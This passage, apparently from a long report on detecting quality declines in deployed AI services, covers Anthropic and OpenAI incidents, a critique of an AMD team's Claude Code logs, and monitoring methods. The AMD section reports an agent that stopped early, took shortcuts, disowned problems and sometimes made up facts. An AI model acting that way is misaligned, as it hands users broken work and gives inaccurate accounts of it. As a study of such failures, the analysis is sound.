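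Passive telemetry had a good chance of detecting this bug. To save computing, Anthropic stores the part of a conversation that the model has already processed, and a request that matches the stored copy costs less. The bug kept changing the conversation, so resumed sessions repeatedly missed the stored copy. Anthropic believes that this caused separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast. The share of requests that miss the stored copy is easy to record without judging the answers. In sessions resumed after an hour, that share should have risen as soon as the bug shipped, but Anthropic mentions no alarm based on it.

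Finally, on April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude's system prompt to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, unless a task needed more, at most 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

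A better test before the release would probably have caught the drop. If the drop was 3 percentage points and a tenth of the tasks changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass, a paired comparison on about 860 tasks would detect it 80% of the time. The size of the drop is somewhat uncertain because the worst result among several evaluations can look bad by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation given that the drop appeared with both models. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt.

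Anthropic says that people who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made it possible to find and fix the problems. Engineers at AMD, for instance, had published an analysis of their own logs. MarginLab's daily benchmark, by contrast, had not flagged the decline by early April.

### How long the faults lasted

| Fault | Share affected | Start | Fix | Days | What led engineers to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
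| Claude: misrouted requests | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | Aug 5, 2025 | Sep 4, 2025 | 30 | User reports |
| Claude: corrupted output | Not published | Aug 25, 2025 | Sep 2, 2025 | 8 | User reports |
| Claude: compiler fault | Not published | Aug 26, 2025 | Sep 4 (Haiku 3.5) and Sep 12, 2025 (Opus 3) | 9 and 17 | User reports for Opus 3; not stated for Haiku 3.5 |
| Codex: older machines | Not published | Not published | By Oct 31, 2025 | Unknown | Evaluations on each type of machine, with support from retention data |
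| Codex: language switching | Under 0.25% of sessions | Not published | Due within days of Oct 31, 2025 | Unknown | A search by engineers, later matched to user reports |
| Codex: lost library settings | Not published | Oct 1, 2025 | Jan 9, 2026 | 100 | An outside developer |
| Claude Code: lower default effort | Most users | Mar 4, 2026 | Apr 7, 2026 | 34 | User reports |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | Sessions resumed after an hour | Mar 26, 2026 | Apr 10, 2026 | 15 | User reports |
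| Claude Code: brevity instruction | Not published | Apr 16, 2026 | Apr 20, 2026 | 4 | A broader evaluation during the investigation |

Each fix date is the day the company first deployed or accepted a repair, though full deployment could come later. The corrected routing, for example, did not reach all of Anthropic's own services until September 16, 42 days after the error began.

User reports, not passive telemetry or scheduled evaluations, prompted all three investigations. But complaints did not expose the problems quickly. Anthropic opened its first investigation about three weeks after the routing error began, and in 2026 it studied complaints for about a month before reversing the first of the three changes. Much of the delay came after users had complained, while staff decided whether the complaints reflected a real problem and then looked for a cause. At that stage, evaluations and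 usage data helped staff identify faults that users could not have named, including the older machines at OpenAI and the brevity instruction at Anthropic.

The three cases also favor user reports because companies have more reason to publish an explanation when thousands of customers are angry. If an evaluation stops a bad version before release, or a drop in retention leads engineers to withdraw it within an hour, customers never notice and the company has little reason to write about it. These cases show that tests and telemetry missed some serious faults for weeks, but not how many other faults the same monitoring caught. Even after releasing the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, OpenAI was watching internal signals as well as user feedback.

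### Later incidents

Codex users complained again in May 2026. IsDown's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026) reproduces the status entry that OpenAI opened on May 15 because of reports that GPT-5.5 was performing worse for some users. OpenAI applied a fix about eight hours later. Editor J, in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, quotes Codex lead Thibault Sottiaux as saying that the team had fixed two issues that "could explain" a decline over roughly the previous 48 hours. User reports again came first, but the company reacted much faster this time. OpenAI did not publish what the two issues were, so outsiders cannot tell whether its monitoring should have found them sooner.

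On August 14, 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra began to return incomplete or malformed answers to some customers. IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026) gives the duration as about 10.5 hours. Software can detect an answer that is cut off or in the wrong format without checking whether the content is right, so telemetry should be good at detecting this kind of fault. The incident record doesn't show how the fault was discovered.

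Many other incidents on status pages are hard to classify, because "degraded performance" can mean slow answers as well as bad ones. OpenAI used the phrase for GPT-6.1 Sol twice in October 2026, and neither incident is a confirmed loss of quality. The first, on October 13, affected Codex and ChatGPT's Work mode, according to *Degraded performance in GPT-6.1 Sol Work mode* (2026), a page on the outage tracker Pingoru. On October 27, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) announced "a potential issue" in three parts of the API. A day later, Pingoru's *Degraded Performace on ChatGPT Work* (2026) listed that incident among recent outages as minor, with no cause or outcome.

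### Complaints without a confirmed fault

Willison thought the Opus 4.1 fault of August 2025 was worth noting because complaints that a model has declined often turn out to be unfounded. If people complain after every release, their complaints will precede every real fault, so the value of complaints as a monitor also depends on how often they are false alarms.

Users praised GPT-6 Astra when OpenAI released it in September 2026, but within days they were complaining. *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news service 快科技, reports that Chinese-speaking users felt the decline most and that many believed OpenAI was sending their requests to cheaper models. The article suggests a shortage of computing power as the reason. It also notes that every new model draws some complaints a few days after release.

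The evidence for a fault is weak. OpenAI released a new version of its ChatGPT and Codex app on September 15, and some users said it helped. The article quotes no statement from OpenAI confirming a decline, although the headline presents the update as an attempt to fix one. Users who install an update hoping for better answers may also notice good answers more.

The article recommends a web page that can test the suspicion about cheaper models. Users give GPT-6 Astra three challenges from the page and paste the replies back in. A language model asked for random numbers tends to produce some more often than others, and the pattern differs between models, so the numbers can indicate which model answered. A match with a cheaper model would be much better evidence than a feeling that the answers are worse, but only if the page has good reference data for each GPT model. 快科技 does not report how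 many people ran the test or what they found.

Google's Gemini attracted similar complaints that autumn. Walker (2026), in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*, reports a poll by the technology site Android Authority with more than 1,200 votes. Over 60 percent of voters said Gemini had got worse in recent months, just under 20 percent said it had not, and 14.6 percent were unsure. Excluding people who do not use Gemini, just under 65 percent thought it had got worse.

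The voters were not a random sample of Gemini users, so the usual margin of error, about 3 points, does not apply. They chose to vote, on a site that had already run a discussion about Gemini getting "dumber", and people with a grievance are more likely to answer such a question. If 20 percent of readers thought Gemini had got worse, and they were seven and a half times as likely to vote as other readers, the poll would have shown 65 percent. There is no earlier poll, or poll about another company's model, to compare it with. Rising standards, like those found among Chatbot Arena's voters, could also produce a majority like this even if the model had not changed.

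The poll also gave engineers almost nothing to investigate. "Recent months" has no start date, and Gemini is a family of models that Google uses in many products. One reader estimated that answers had become less comprehensive "by a factor of about five", which Google could check against its records of answer length, but most votes included no such detail. Gemini may still have declined. Early complaints about Anthropic's models in August 2025 also looked like ordinary grumbling, and a real fault caused at least some of them.

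A company can learn more from complaints by recording where each one came from, as OpenAI did with its improved feedback command. If one group of servers draws far more than its share of complaints, it probably has a fault. If every group draws about its share, a new default or system prompt could still have made answers worse for everyone. The company could test that by returning a random sample of users to the old version and comparing how often they complain with how often other users do.

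## One engineering team's logs of its coding agent

Claude Code, a coding agent, saves every session on the user's computer, including each file it opens and each edit it makes, so a team can review months of work without having set up a test beforehand. On April 2, 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, used such records in a public complaint on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* brought the complaint to a wider audience within days.

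Laurenzo filed the complaint, but Ben Vanik analyzed the data, according to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026). The two work together on an open-source AI compiler. The analysis, in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls (single actions, such as reading a file or running a command) from January 30 to April 1. The logs seem to be Vanik's own, so this is close to a study of one user. Claude had deleted most of the January logs by mistake, so the baseline from before the decline covers only two weeks.

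### What Vanik measured

The main measure is the number of files the agent reads per edit. An agent that changes a function without reading the code that calls it may well break that code. Vanik's agent also began to insert new lines between a comment and the function it described, which suggests that the agent had not read the file first.

| Measure | Jan 30 to Feb 12 | Feb 13 to Mar 7 | Mar 8 to 23 |
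|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Whole-file rewrites, as a share of changes to files | 4.9% | Not published | 10.0% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Visible reversals ("oh wait", "actually") per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |

Rewriting a whole file is quicker than making a precise edit, but it can lose details that the agent did not mean to change. Interruptions are the most direct measure of quality in the table, because Vanik pressed escape when they saw the agent going wrong. But closer supervision also leads to more interruptions, and after March 8 Vanik went back from running many unattended agents to supervising one session at a time.

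Vanik also wrote a script that checks the agent's last message whenever the agent stops working. If the message contains one of about fifty phrases, such as "should I continue" or "good stopping point", the script makes the agent continue. It did this 173 times in the 17 days after March 8, including 43 times on March 18, and never before March 8.

The zero before March 8 probably means very little, because the script apparently did not exist yet. Vanik built it because of this behavior and added each phrase after a particular incident. The agent was already making excuses in the earlier period. According to the same analysis, Vanik had to correct it for disowning a problem six times before March 8 and 13 times afterwards. The script is also triggered by the words "known issue" whether the agent is dodging work or describing a real known issue.

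Vanik's prompts also changed. The share that showed frustration rose from 5.8 to 9.8 percent, and the word "great" became about half as common. The most dramatic figure is a 642 percent rise in "simplest", Vanik's word for the agent's shortcuts, but the published rates and totals imply only 4 uses before March 8 and 19 after. Per thousand words, praise fell by about a sixth, and swearing and complaint rose by about a fifth. This is a modest change in mood, and by then Vanik was already sure that the agent had got worse.

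### Sums that do not add up

Claude Opus 4.6, the model suspected of declining, analyzed the logs itself. Reads and edits are easy to count, and nothing suggests that the model slanted the totals, but it made mistakes. The analysis gives a total of 173 interventions, but the daily counts add up to 176 and the category counts to 149. A chart marks the week of March 16 as the lowest for reads per edit, but the week two lines below it is lower.

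The analysis makes a larger mistake about cost. It reports that requests to Anthropic's servers rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, although Vanik typed about the same number of prompts (5,608 and 5,701). It attributes an increase of at least tenfold to the agent's failures and retries. But a prompt normally takes at least one request to answer, so with 5,608 prompts in February, most of that month's requests must be missing from the count.

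Logs from other users give a rough idea of the true figure. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 people who used Claude Code or Codex for their daily work. Each user request took 8.8 calls to the model on average. At that rate, Vanik's February prompts would have needed about 49,000 calls, and March's total would be about two and a half times February's rather than eighty times, an increase that deliberate expansion could fully explain.

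Vanik also picked the measures after feeling the decline, so anything in the logs that stayed level or improved was less likely to end up in the analysis. But this selection can't make a stable ratio fall by two thirds over tens of thousands of edits.

### Other reasons to read less

Vanik chose the agents' work, just as drivers chose their trips in the driving studies, and that work changed. In February, one to three agents at a time worked on two parts of the compiler. By early March, five to ten or more worked across ten projects. The published percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the two baseline weeks and about 14,400 in the following three and a half weeks.

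Such a change in the usage mix could by itself lower the ratio a lot. Suppose careful repairs to old code take ten reads per edit and new code takes two. If half of all edits are repairs, the overall ratio is 6 reads per edit. If repairs shrink to a tenth of the edits, it drops to 2.8. Vanik could have tested this by comparing similar jobs within one project, but published only the totals.

The ratio also misses some reading. An agent can read a file by printing it with a shell command, and shell commands made up 47 percent of Claude's tool calls in the logs of Zhu and colleagues. In Vanik's data, actions other than ordinary reads and edits grew from 46 to 54 percent of all actions, and some of them may have been reads. Agents can also hand research to subagents, which are helper agents they start. Subagents made 26 percent of Vanik's requests in March, and it is unclear whether the ratio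 counts what they read.

The model also changed. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in early February, so the first days of the baseline probably came largely from its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Christie (2026), in *Claude Code EAP Report*, compared the two in one user's logs of 2,837 tasks. Opus 4.6 spent 2.3 times as long exploring the code before acting and made a formal plan for 12.3 percent of tasks, compared with 1.8 percent for Opus 4.5. Christie warns that the Opus 4.6 data cover only 13 days. These results are some evidence against the idea that the new model simply reads less, unless it moved its reading to subagents, which were more often read-only researchers under Opus 4.6.

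Even in March, Vanik's agent did not read unusually little compared with other people's agents. In Zhu and colleagues' data on 37 Claude users, there were about 1.8 reads per edit, and 17 percent of changes to files were whole-file rewrites. Most of that work used later models and involved other kinds of software, so the comparison can't establish what Vanik's figures should have been. It does show that 2.0 reads per edit is compatible with ordinary use, and that the unusual part of Vanik's data is the high starting point.

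### The dispute over hidden reasoning

Vanik attributed the decline to Claude reasoning less. Claude Code used to store the text of the reasoning in its logs, but that text disappeared between March 5 and March 12. Each block of reasoning still came with a signature, a long string of characters. In 7,146 blocks that had both text and signature, their lengths were closely correlated (0.971), so Vanik used signatures to estimate the length of reasoning that was no longer visible.

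| Period | Estimated median length of reasoning (characters) |
|---|---|
| Jan 30 to Feb 8 | 2,200 |
| Late February | 720 |
| Mar 1 to 5 | 560 |
| From Mar 12 | 600 |

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on GitHub and, as bcherny, on Hacker News. Cherny wrote that hiding the text changed only the display, not the reasoning itself, and warned that a model reading old logs might take the missing text to mean that no reasoning had occurred. That warning is fair for the March logs, but it doesn't apply to the February fall, because every block was visible until March 4 and anyone could have counted its characters directly.

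For February, Cherny pointed to the switch on the 9th to adaptive thinking as the default with Opus 4.6, which means the model now sets how long it reasons on each turn. Cherny also cited the lowering of the default effort level in early March, which Fortune (2026) reports was a response to users who felt that Claude was using too many tokens.

Adaptive thinking could lower the median length per turn without reducing the total. Suppose the model used to write 2,000 characters on each of five turns, and now writes 500 on four easy turns and 8,000 on a hard one. The total is still 10,000 characters, but the median has fallen from 2,000 to 500. The average, or the length on hard turns alone, would have been more informative than the median that Vanik published.

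Vanik replied that the decline had continued with effort set to maximum and adaptive thinking turned off. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, Laurenzo wrote on GitHub that no combination of effort settings had stopped the agent from preferring shortcuts. If the settings worked as described, Cherny's two changes can't explain the problems the team saw while those settings were on. But neither Vanik nor Laurenzo published a comparison of sessions with and without the settings, or the dates when they changed them.

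Vanik suspected that Anthropic was rationing reasoning on subscription plans when its servers were busy, and estimated that reasoning had fallen by about 90%. The published medians suggest a drop of a little under 75%. Anthropic told Axios that its changes had nothing to do with a shortage of computing power (*Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, 2026).

The logs contain little evidence of rationing. After the text disappeared, estimated reasoning was slightly longer in working hours than in the evening and at night, the reverse of what Vanik had expected. The analysis emphasizes the variation between hours, which grew from a factor of 2.6 to a factor of 8.8. But all of that growth comes from 1 a.m. and 6 a.m., which had only 13 and 50 blocks of reasoning, and without them the factor is still 2.6. A much better test would have been to send the same prompts through a subscription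 and through the paid API and compare the signatures.

A few hours after the first reply, another user gave Anthropic permission to look at five bad sessions. Cherny reported that every request in them had been sent at high effort, but that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts, such as a version number. The turns with long reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested turning off adaptive thinking while the team investigated. The user tried it and soon posted more bad sessions.

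Five sessions picked by an unhappy user can't show how common the problem was. But Anthropic had records of the amount of reasoning on each turn, so it could have charted the share of turns with no reasoning, across all users, from the day adaptive thinking became the default.

### A fall before the first confirmed fault

Only one of the three faults that Anthropic later confirmed, the lower default effort introduced on March 4, could have affected more than the last week of Vanik's logs. These are the weekly figures for reads per edit.

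| Week beginning | Reads per edit | Change at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Jan 26 (from Friday only) | 21.8 | |
| Feb 2 | 6.3 | |
| Feb 9 | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking becomes the default (Feb 9) |
| Feb 16 | 2.8 | |
| Feb 23 | 3.2 | |
| Mar 2 | 2.5 | Lower default effort (Mar 4) |
| Mar 9 | 2.2 | |
| Mar 16 | 1.7 | |
| Mar 23 | 2.0 | Bug that deletes earlier reasoning (Mar 26) |
| Mar 30 (to Wednesday) | 1.6 | |

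By the second half of February the ratio was about 3, so nearly four fifths of the fall from 6.6 to 2.0 came before the first confirmed fault. The lower default effort may have contributed to the rest, if Vanik was using the default at the time. The expansion to many agents doesn't explain the February fall well either, since Vanik dates it to early March.

The introduction of adaptive thinking coincides with the decline, but Anthropic's April account of the faults does not include it. VibeCodeHQ reports that Cherny "confirmed" there was no other internal change to blame, which leaves users without an explanation. The logs are consistent with two possibilities. Adaptive thinking may have made the agent careless on this team's unusually hard work, in C and graphics drivers, while helping most people, or the compiler project may have moved from studying old code to writing new code.

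Estimated reasoning length also doesn't match the timing of the complaints. It was as low in the first days of March as after March 12, yet Vanik dates the collapse to March 8 and says the team was still adding agents just before then. If short reasoning was the cause, its effects either took weeks to become obvious or became obvious only once there were too many agents for one person to correct.

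The analysis lacks a reference standard. Claude Code's logs include the results of the commands it runs, so Vanik could have counted how often an edit led to a failed build or test, and checked whether the failures happened because the agent had not read a file. A rise in failures in mid-February would have tied the fall in reading to worse work, while a steady rate would have suggested that the agent had only changed how it worked.

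Logs are much easier to interpret when they record the changed setting itself, because nobody has to infer the change from the agent's behavior. In *I Scanned 95 Days of My Claude Code Logs*, Tsai traced an unannounced change to March 6, when Claude Code began discarding its stored copy of a conversation after five minutes instead of an hour.

### When a daily chart would have signaled

Vanik did this analysis retrospectively. If the team had plotted reads per edit every day, it might have noticed the decline sooner, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of when.

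From mid-February on, the weekly ratio typically changed by about 20 percent from week to week. That implies chance variation of about 14 percent in a single week's figure and, if the days are independent, 37 percent in a single day's. On a logarithmic scale, the fall from 5.7 (the average of the first two full weeks) to 3.0 (the average of the next two) is about 1.7 times the daily variation. A CUSUM chart with the settings used earlier would need about five days to detect it, so if the fall began on February 16, the alarm would have come around February 20.

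February's figures were probably noisier than that, because the agents were making far fewer edits. With twice the variation, detection would take about two weeks, so the alarm would have come at the start of March, still a few days before the first confirmed fault and a month before Laurenzo's complaint.

This assumes that the team already knew what was normal. A chart started on January 30 would have had only that first weekend, at 21.8 reads per edit, as a baseline. It would probably have raised an alarm in the first week of February, when the ratio fell to 6.3. This 71 percent drop was as large as the one from 6.6 to 2.0 that Vanik took as proof of decline. The weekend's figure may be a fluke, since it rests on perhaps a hundred edits or fewer. But the team was delighted with Claude in the first week of February, and anyone who had investigated would have found an agent that was reading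 far less than before and doing excellent work.

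## Silent updates and changing usage

Driving records and AI usage logs both build up during ordinary activity, without anyone having to set a test, and can reveal problems with everyday tasks that a test leaves out. But an older driver is one person, whose skills fade over months or years and whose past driving provides a baseline. A deployed AI system serves a changing group of users, and its engineers can make it worse for some or all of them in an afternoon.

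### One driver, many users

Most of the confirmed declines in AI services began on a particular day, when someone changed a setting, a prompt or a server. They are easier to find than gradual declines because a company that knows when it made a change can compare the days before and after it. But the change may also make the old baseline invalid. Xie argues that after detecting a shift, a team may have to discard its earlier calibration and rebuild it, whereas a driver's records from last year remain a fair comparison unless something in the driver's life has changed.

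Engineers can also undo a change. If users repeat fewer requests within hours of a return to the old version, the new version probably caused the extra repeats. Engineers can also release an update to only some users and treat the rest as a control group, a comparison that isn't possible for an individual driver.

Engineers can save a copy of a model, which is their greatest advantage over doctors, who cannot have a patient's younger self repeat an everyday task such as driving. For example, engineers can give February's version and April's version the same thousand requests and compare the answers.

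Many drivers with MCI avoid trips they find hard, but a model receives whatever its users send. Its logs therefore depend on who its users are and what they want done, and both can change faster than the model does.

### How a changing mix hides a decline

A shift towards harder tasks lowers the average success rate of an unchanged model, and a shift towards easier tasks can hide a real decline. The table uses the same invented coding assistant as before, which completes 90 percent of easy tasks and 50 percent of hard ones.

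| Period | Share of easy tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average in the logs | Average at the original 80/20 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 90% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Same model, harder work | 50% | 90% | 50% | 70% | 82% |
| Worse model, easier work | 95% | 85% | 45% | 83% | 77% |

In the third row, the model has lost 5 points on both kinds of task, but the average still rises because the service now gets so few hard tasks.

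The last column shows the simplest correction, reweighting. The provider sorts tasks into groups, measures the success rate in each, and averages the rates, weighting each group by its share of tasks in a fixed earlier period. For the third row, that gives 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 45 = 77 percent, which makes the 5-point loss visible again.

Reweighting makes the result noisier. Hard tasks are only 5 percent of the sessions in the third row but carry a fifth of the weight, so the adjusted average needs about twice as many sessions as the plain one for the same precision. Reweighting also works only if hard tasks are equally difficult in both periods. If they become harder and the model solves 40 percent of them instead of 50, the adjusted average falls from 82 to 80 percent even though the model has not changed.

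### Seven months of Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows how fast the mix of tasks can change. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model classified the work in each session from its transcript. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent, while the share spent operating software, such as deploying or configuring it, rose from 14 to 21 percent. Writing and data analysis together rose from about 10 to 20 percent.

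Anthropic also estimated what each task would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the value of the typical task rose by about 25 percent over the seven months. These estimates are coarse, and a more expensive task is not necessarily harder. But values also rose within each of the main kinds of work, by about 43 percent for building software, 34 percent for operating it and 32 percent for fixing it. A team that reweighted only by kind of work would treat fixes from October and April as equivalent, even though the April ones were apparently bigger jobs.

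Success rates depend on who is using the model as well as on the tasks. Anthropic's strictest measure, verified success, requires hard evidence such as passing tests or saved work. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice at the task met this standard 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher, after adjusting for factors including the kind and value of the work. If everyone except novices succeeded 30 percent of the time, an increase in novices from 10 to 30 percent of sessions would lower the average from 28.5 to 25.5 percent.

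A change in the mix of users would also affect several passive signals. A typical prompt from an expert led to 3,200 words of output and one from a novice to about 600, so average answer length depends on who is asking. Among sessions that ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19 percent without getting any code, compared with 5 to 7 percent for other users. An advertising campaign that brought in many novices could therefore look like a decline in the model.

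Using these categories to correct the average is difficult because the model's own quality can affect them. Repair sessions may have become rarer because Claude was writing fewer bugs. If so, reweighting to October's mix would remove part of a real improvement, and if Claude later began to write more bugs, the same correction could hide part of the decline. The expertise rating has a similar flaw, since one of its signals is whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user. A model that makes more mistakes gets more corrections, which could make its users look more expert.

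A monitor should therefore sort sessions by facts that exist before the model answers, such as the user's first message, the programming language or the size of the project, and the sorting program has to stay the same. According to separate records, more than 90 percent of the sessions that Anthropic's classifier labeled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes, but judgments of difficulty or expertise are harder to verify.

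The study covers seven months, including March and April 2026, when three faults made Claude Code worse for weeks. Success in sessions that produced code still rose over the whole period, among software professionals and everyone else. A seven-month trend can easily rise despite a few bad weeks, particularly when the company releases a better model partway through. To look for the faults in these data, Anthropic would have to compare similar sessions week by week.

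A small team has the same problem but less data to solve it with. Vanik's group at AMD, for example, went from running a few agents in parallel to running ten or more while its reads per edit were falling.

### Alarms during the pandemic

Hospitals had already encountered this problem with simpler AI. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, studied a program that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They compared the third week before each hospital system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 percent. Total alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day, although the number of patients had fallen by 35 percent.

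Wong and colleagues attribute the higher share to the change in patients. Hospitals had canceled planned operations, and the remaining patients were sicker on average. The study's figures make it possible to roughly separate the two effects. If 3,525 healthy-looking patients had stayed away and nothing else had changed, the same 953 daily alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have given a share of 14 percent. The other 410 daily alerts must have come from patients who were sicker, or whom the program at least rated as sicker.

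The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. Wong and colleagues did not measure the program's accuracy, so the alerts may have been at least as good as before, though they still burdened an overstretched staff. The alert rate alone could not have shown whether the program was broken or the hospital was full of very ill people.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of a model that looks for 14 kinds of finding in chest X-rays. The tests used 239,235 images from a Canadian hospital group, taken from 2016 to 2020. The model's average AUC stayed about level through the first wave of COVID-19, even though the patients had changed. A separate monitor detected the change, with a delay, by comparing the images and the model's outputs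 with earlier ones. It did not need correct answers to do this.

The model could have worsened even though its average score stayed steady. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings. In other experiments, Kore and colleagues deliberately changed the patient mix and found that scores for single findings moved more than averages did, but were also noisier.

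The input monitor needed large samples. With 4,000 images, it detected a change once the researchers had replaced 40 percent of the sample with images of men only. With 500 images, it missed the change even when they had replaced half. A small hospital might need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays.

Kore and colleagues also describe how a scheduled test can miss a change in users. In a version of their example with slightly different figures, a hospital with 90 percent male patients tests its model every month on 90 men and 10 women. If 8 percent of the alerts for men and 20 percent of those for women are false, the test gives a false-alert rate of 9.2 percent. Later, 90 percent of the patients are women. The monthly test still gives 9.2 percent, but the real rate is now 18.8 percent. A fixed benchmark avoids false alarms from a changing usage mix, but it measures how well the model does work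 that people may no longer bring.

Later research shows that an alarm about changed inputs is weak evidence of harm by itself. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested two public chest X-ray models that convert each image into 1,024 internal numbers and calculate their answers from those. They altered the internal numbers in directions that don't affect the final calculation, so every answer stayed the same. A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor of the outputs never did.

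The team also altered the images themselves in ten ways, such as blurring them or changing the contrast, each at three strengths. This was a stress test, and the team does not claim that each alteration matches something that happens in hospitals. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97 percent of cases and the output monitor in 52 percent. The average shift in the models' output probabilities best predicted how much less accurate those probabilities became, while the internal signals did no better than always guessing the average loss. An internal signal did best for some other measures of performance, though. Both models had failed a quality threshold that Badea and colleagues set in advance, so the monitors may rank differently on good models. The six trials with unchanged answers are more convincing, because they don't depend on how good the models are.

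A monitor that compares the topics of this week's requests to a language model with last month's would raise an alarm every September, when students return. The alarm would be a good reason to recheck quality on student work, but not to withdraw an update.

### Corrections and who can make them

Reweighting is one of several ways to tell whether a model has become worse or users are giving it different tasks. The others come from surgery, controlled experiments and software engineering.

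| Remedy | Provider | Business building on the model | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting to a fixed mix | All traffic | Its own traffic | Personal logs or published data |
| Risk-adjusted chart | Yes | Yes, if it records outcomes | Personal logs only |
| Random share kept on the old version | Yes | While the provider still offers that version | No |
| Replay of stored requests | Private conversations | Its own requests | Public conversations or personal logs |
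| Pinned version | Decides what to offer | Where offered | Where offered |
| Change log | Complete internal record | The published part, plus its own changes | The published part |

### Charts that allow for hard cases

Surgeons have long objected to simple league tables, because a surgeon who takes the most dangerous cases will lose more patients. A chart of results over time has the same flaw. According to *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* (2024), a standard CUSUM chart may signal because the mix of patients has changed, even when the surgery is as good as before. Stefan Steiner and colleagues solved this by adjusting the chart for each patient's risk before the operation.

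In a CUSUM for yes-or-no outcomes, as *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (2024) sets it out, each case adds a score W to the running sum:

W = log(θ₁/θ₀) after a failure, and W = log((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)) after a success

Here θ₀ is the normal chance of failure and θ₁ is the chance after a decline. Risk adjustment gives each case its own θ₀ and θ₁.

The invented coding assistant normally fails 10 percent of easy tasks and 50 percent of hard ones. The chart is set to detect a decline that doubles its odds of failure, which would raise these rates to 18.2 and 66.7 percent.

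| | Score after a failure | Score after a success | Average score, healthy model | Average score, declined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | +0.60 | −0.10 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Hard task | +0.29 | −0.41 | −0.06 | +0.06 |

A failed easy task is stronger evidence of decline than a failed hard one, so it adds about twice as much to the sum. The last two columns show that, on both kinds of task, the average score is negative for a healthy model and positive for a declined one, so the sum tends to fall for the first and rise for the second whatever the mix. An unadjusted chart could lead readers to mistake a change in the mix for a decline in the model. When the share of easy tasks drops from 80 to 50 percent, overall failures rise from 18 to 30 percent, about as much as if the odds of failure had doubled under the old mix.

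With a limit of 4.5 and the original mix, a standard approximation gives a detection delay of a little over 100 tasks and about one false alarm every 3,000 tasks. A busy service would need a higher limit. Doubling the limit slightly more than doubles the delay but makes false alarms nearly a hundred times rarer.

Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, recommend this chart for monitoring surgeons. In their simulations, it detected changes better than a popular display that adds up the differences between expected and actual outcomes. They warn that pooling results over long periods can delay detection.

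The method assumes that the risk scores are accurate. Surgical patients are scored with a standard system before the operation. An AI provider would have to estimate the scores from a period when the model was known to be working well, using only what was in the request, and then check the outcome of each task. This might be possible for coding tasks with automated tests, but advice and essays seldom have a clear outcome. The mix of easy and hard tasks can still affect how often false alarms occur, since hard tasks move the sum faster. For this reason, *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* (2022) proposes a way to simulate different patient populations.

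### Keeping some users on the old version

A provider can avoid most of these estimates by keeping a small random share of users on the old version and continuing the side-by-side comparison from the canary release. Both groups then have the same usage mix, apart from chance, so the provider doesn't have to know what makes a task hard or which features of the mix have changed.

If success falls from 82 percent on the old version to 80 percent on the new one, the old version needs about 2,900 independent sessions for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the old version gets 1 percent of the traffic, the service has to handle about 290,000 sessions to reach that number. Assigning each user, instead of each request, to a version increases the number of sessions needed, but it avoids switching someone between versions in the middle of a project.

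The comparison can detect only problems caused by something that differs between the groups. The "old version" should therefore include the old system prompt, default settings and agent software, because the confirmed Claude Code faults of 2026 were in those layers. A fault in shared equipment, such as the load balancer, would harm both groups, so the comparison would miss it. But if the old version runs on a few servers of its own, a fault in those servers could be mistaken for a difference between the versions.

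Williams and colleagues found variation even while a single model was in service. The difference between successive models was larger than this variation only in the categories that varied most. Comparing last month with this month could therefore detect a large effect of an update, but might mistake ordinary variation for a small effect. This is a reason to run the old and new versions at the same time.

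### Replaying old requests

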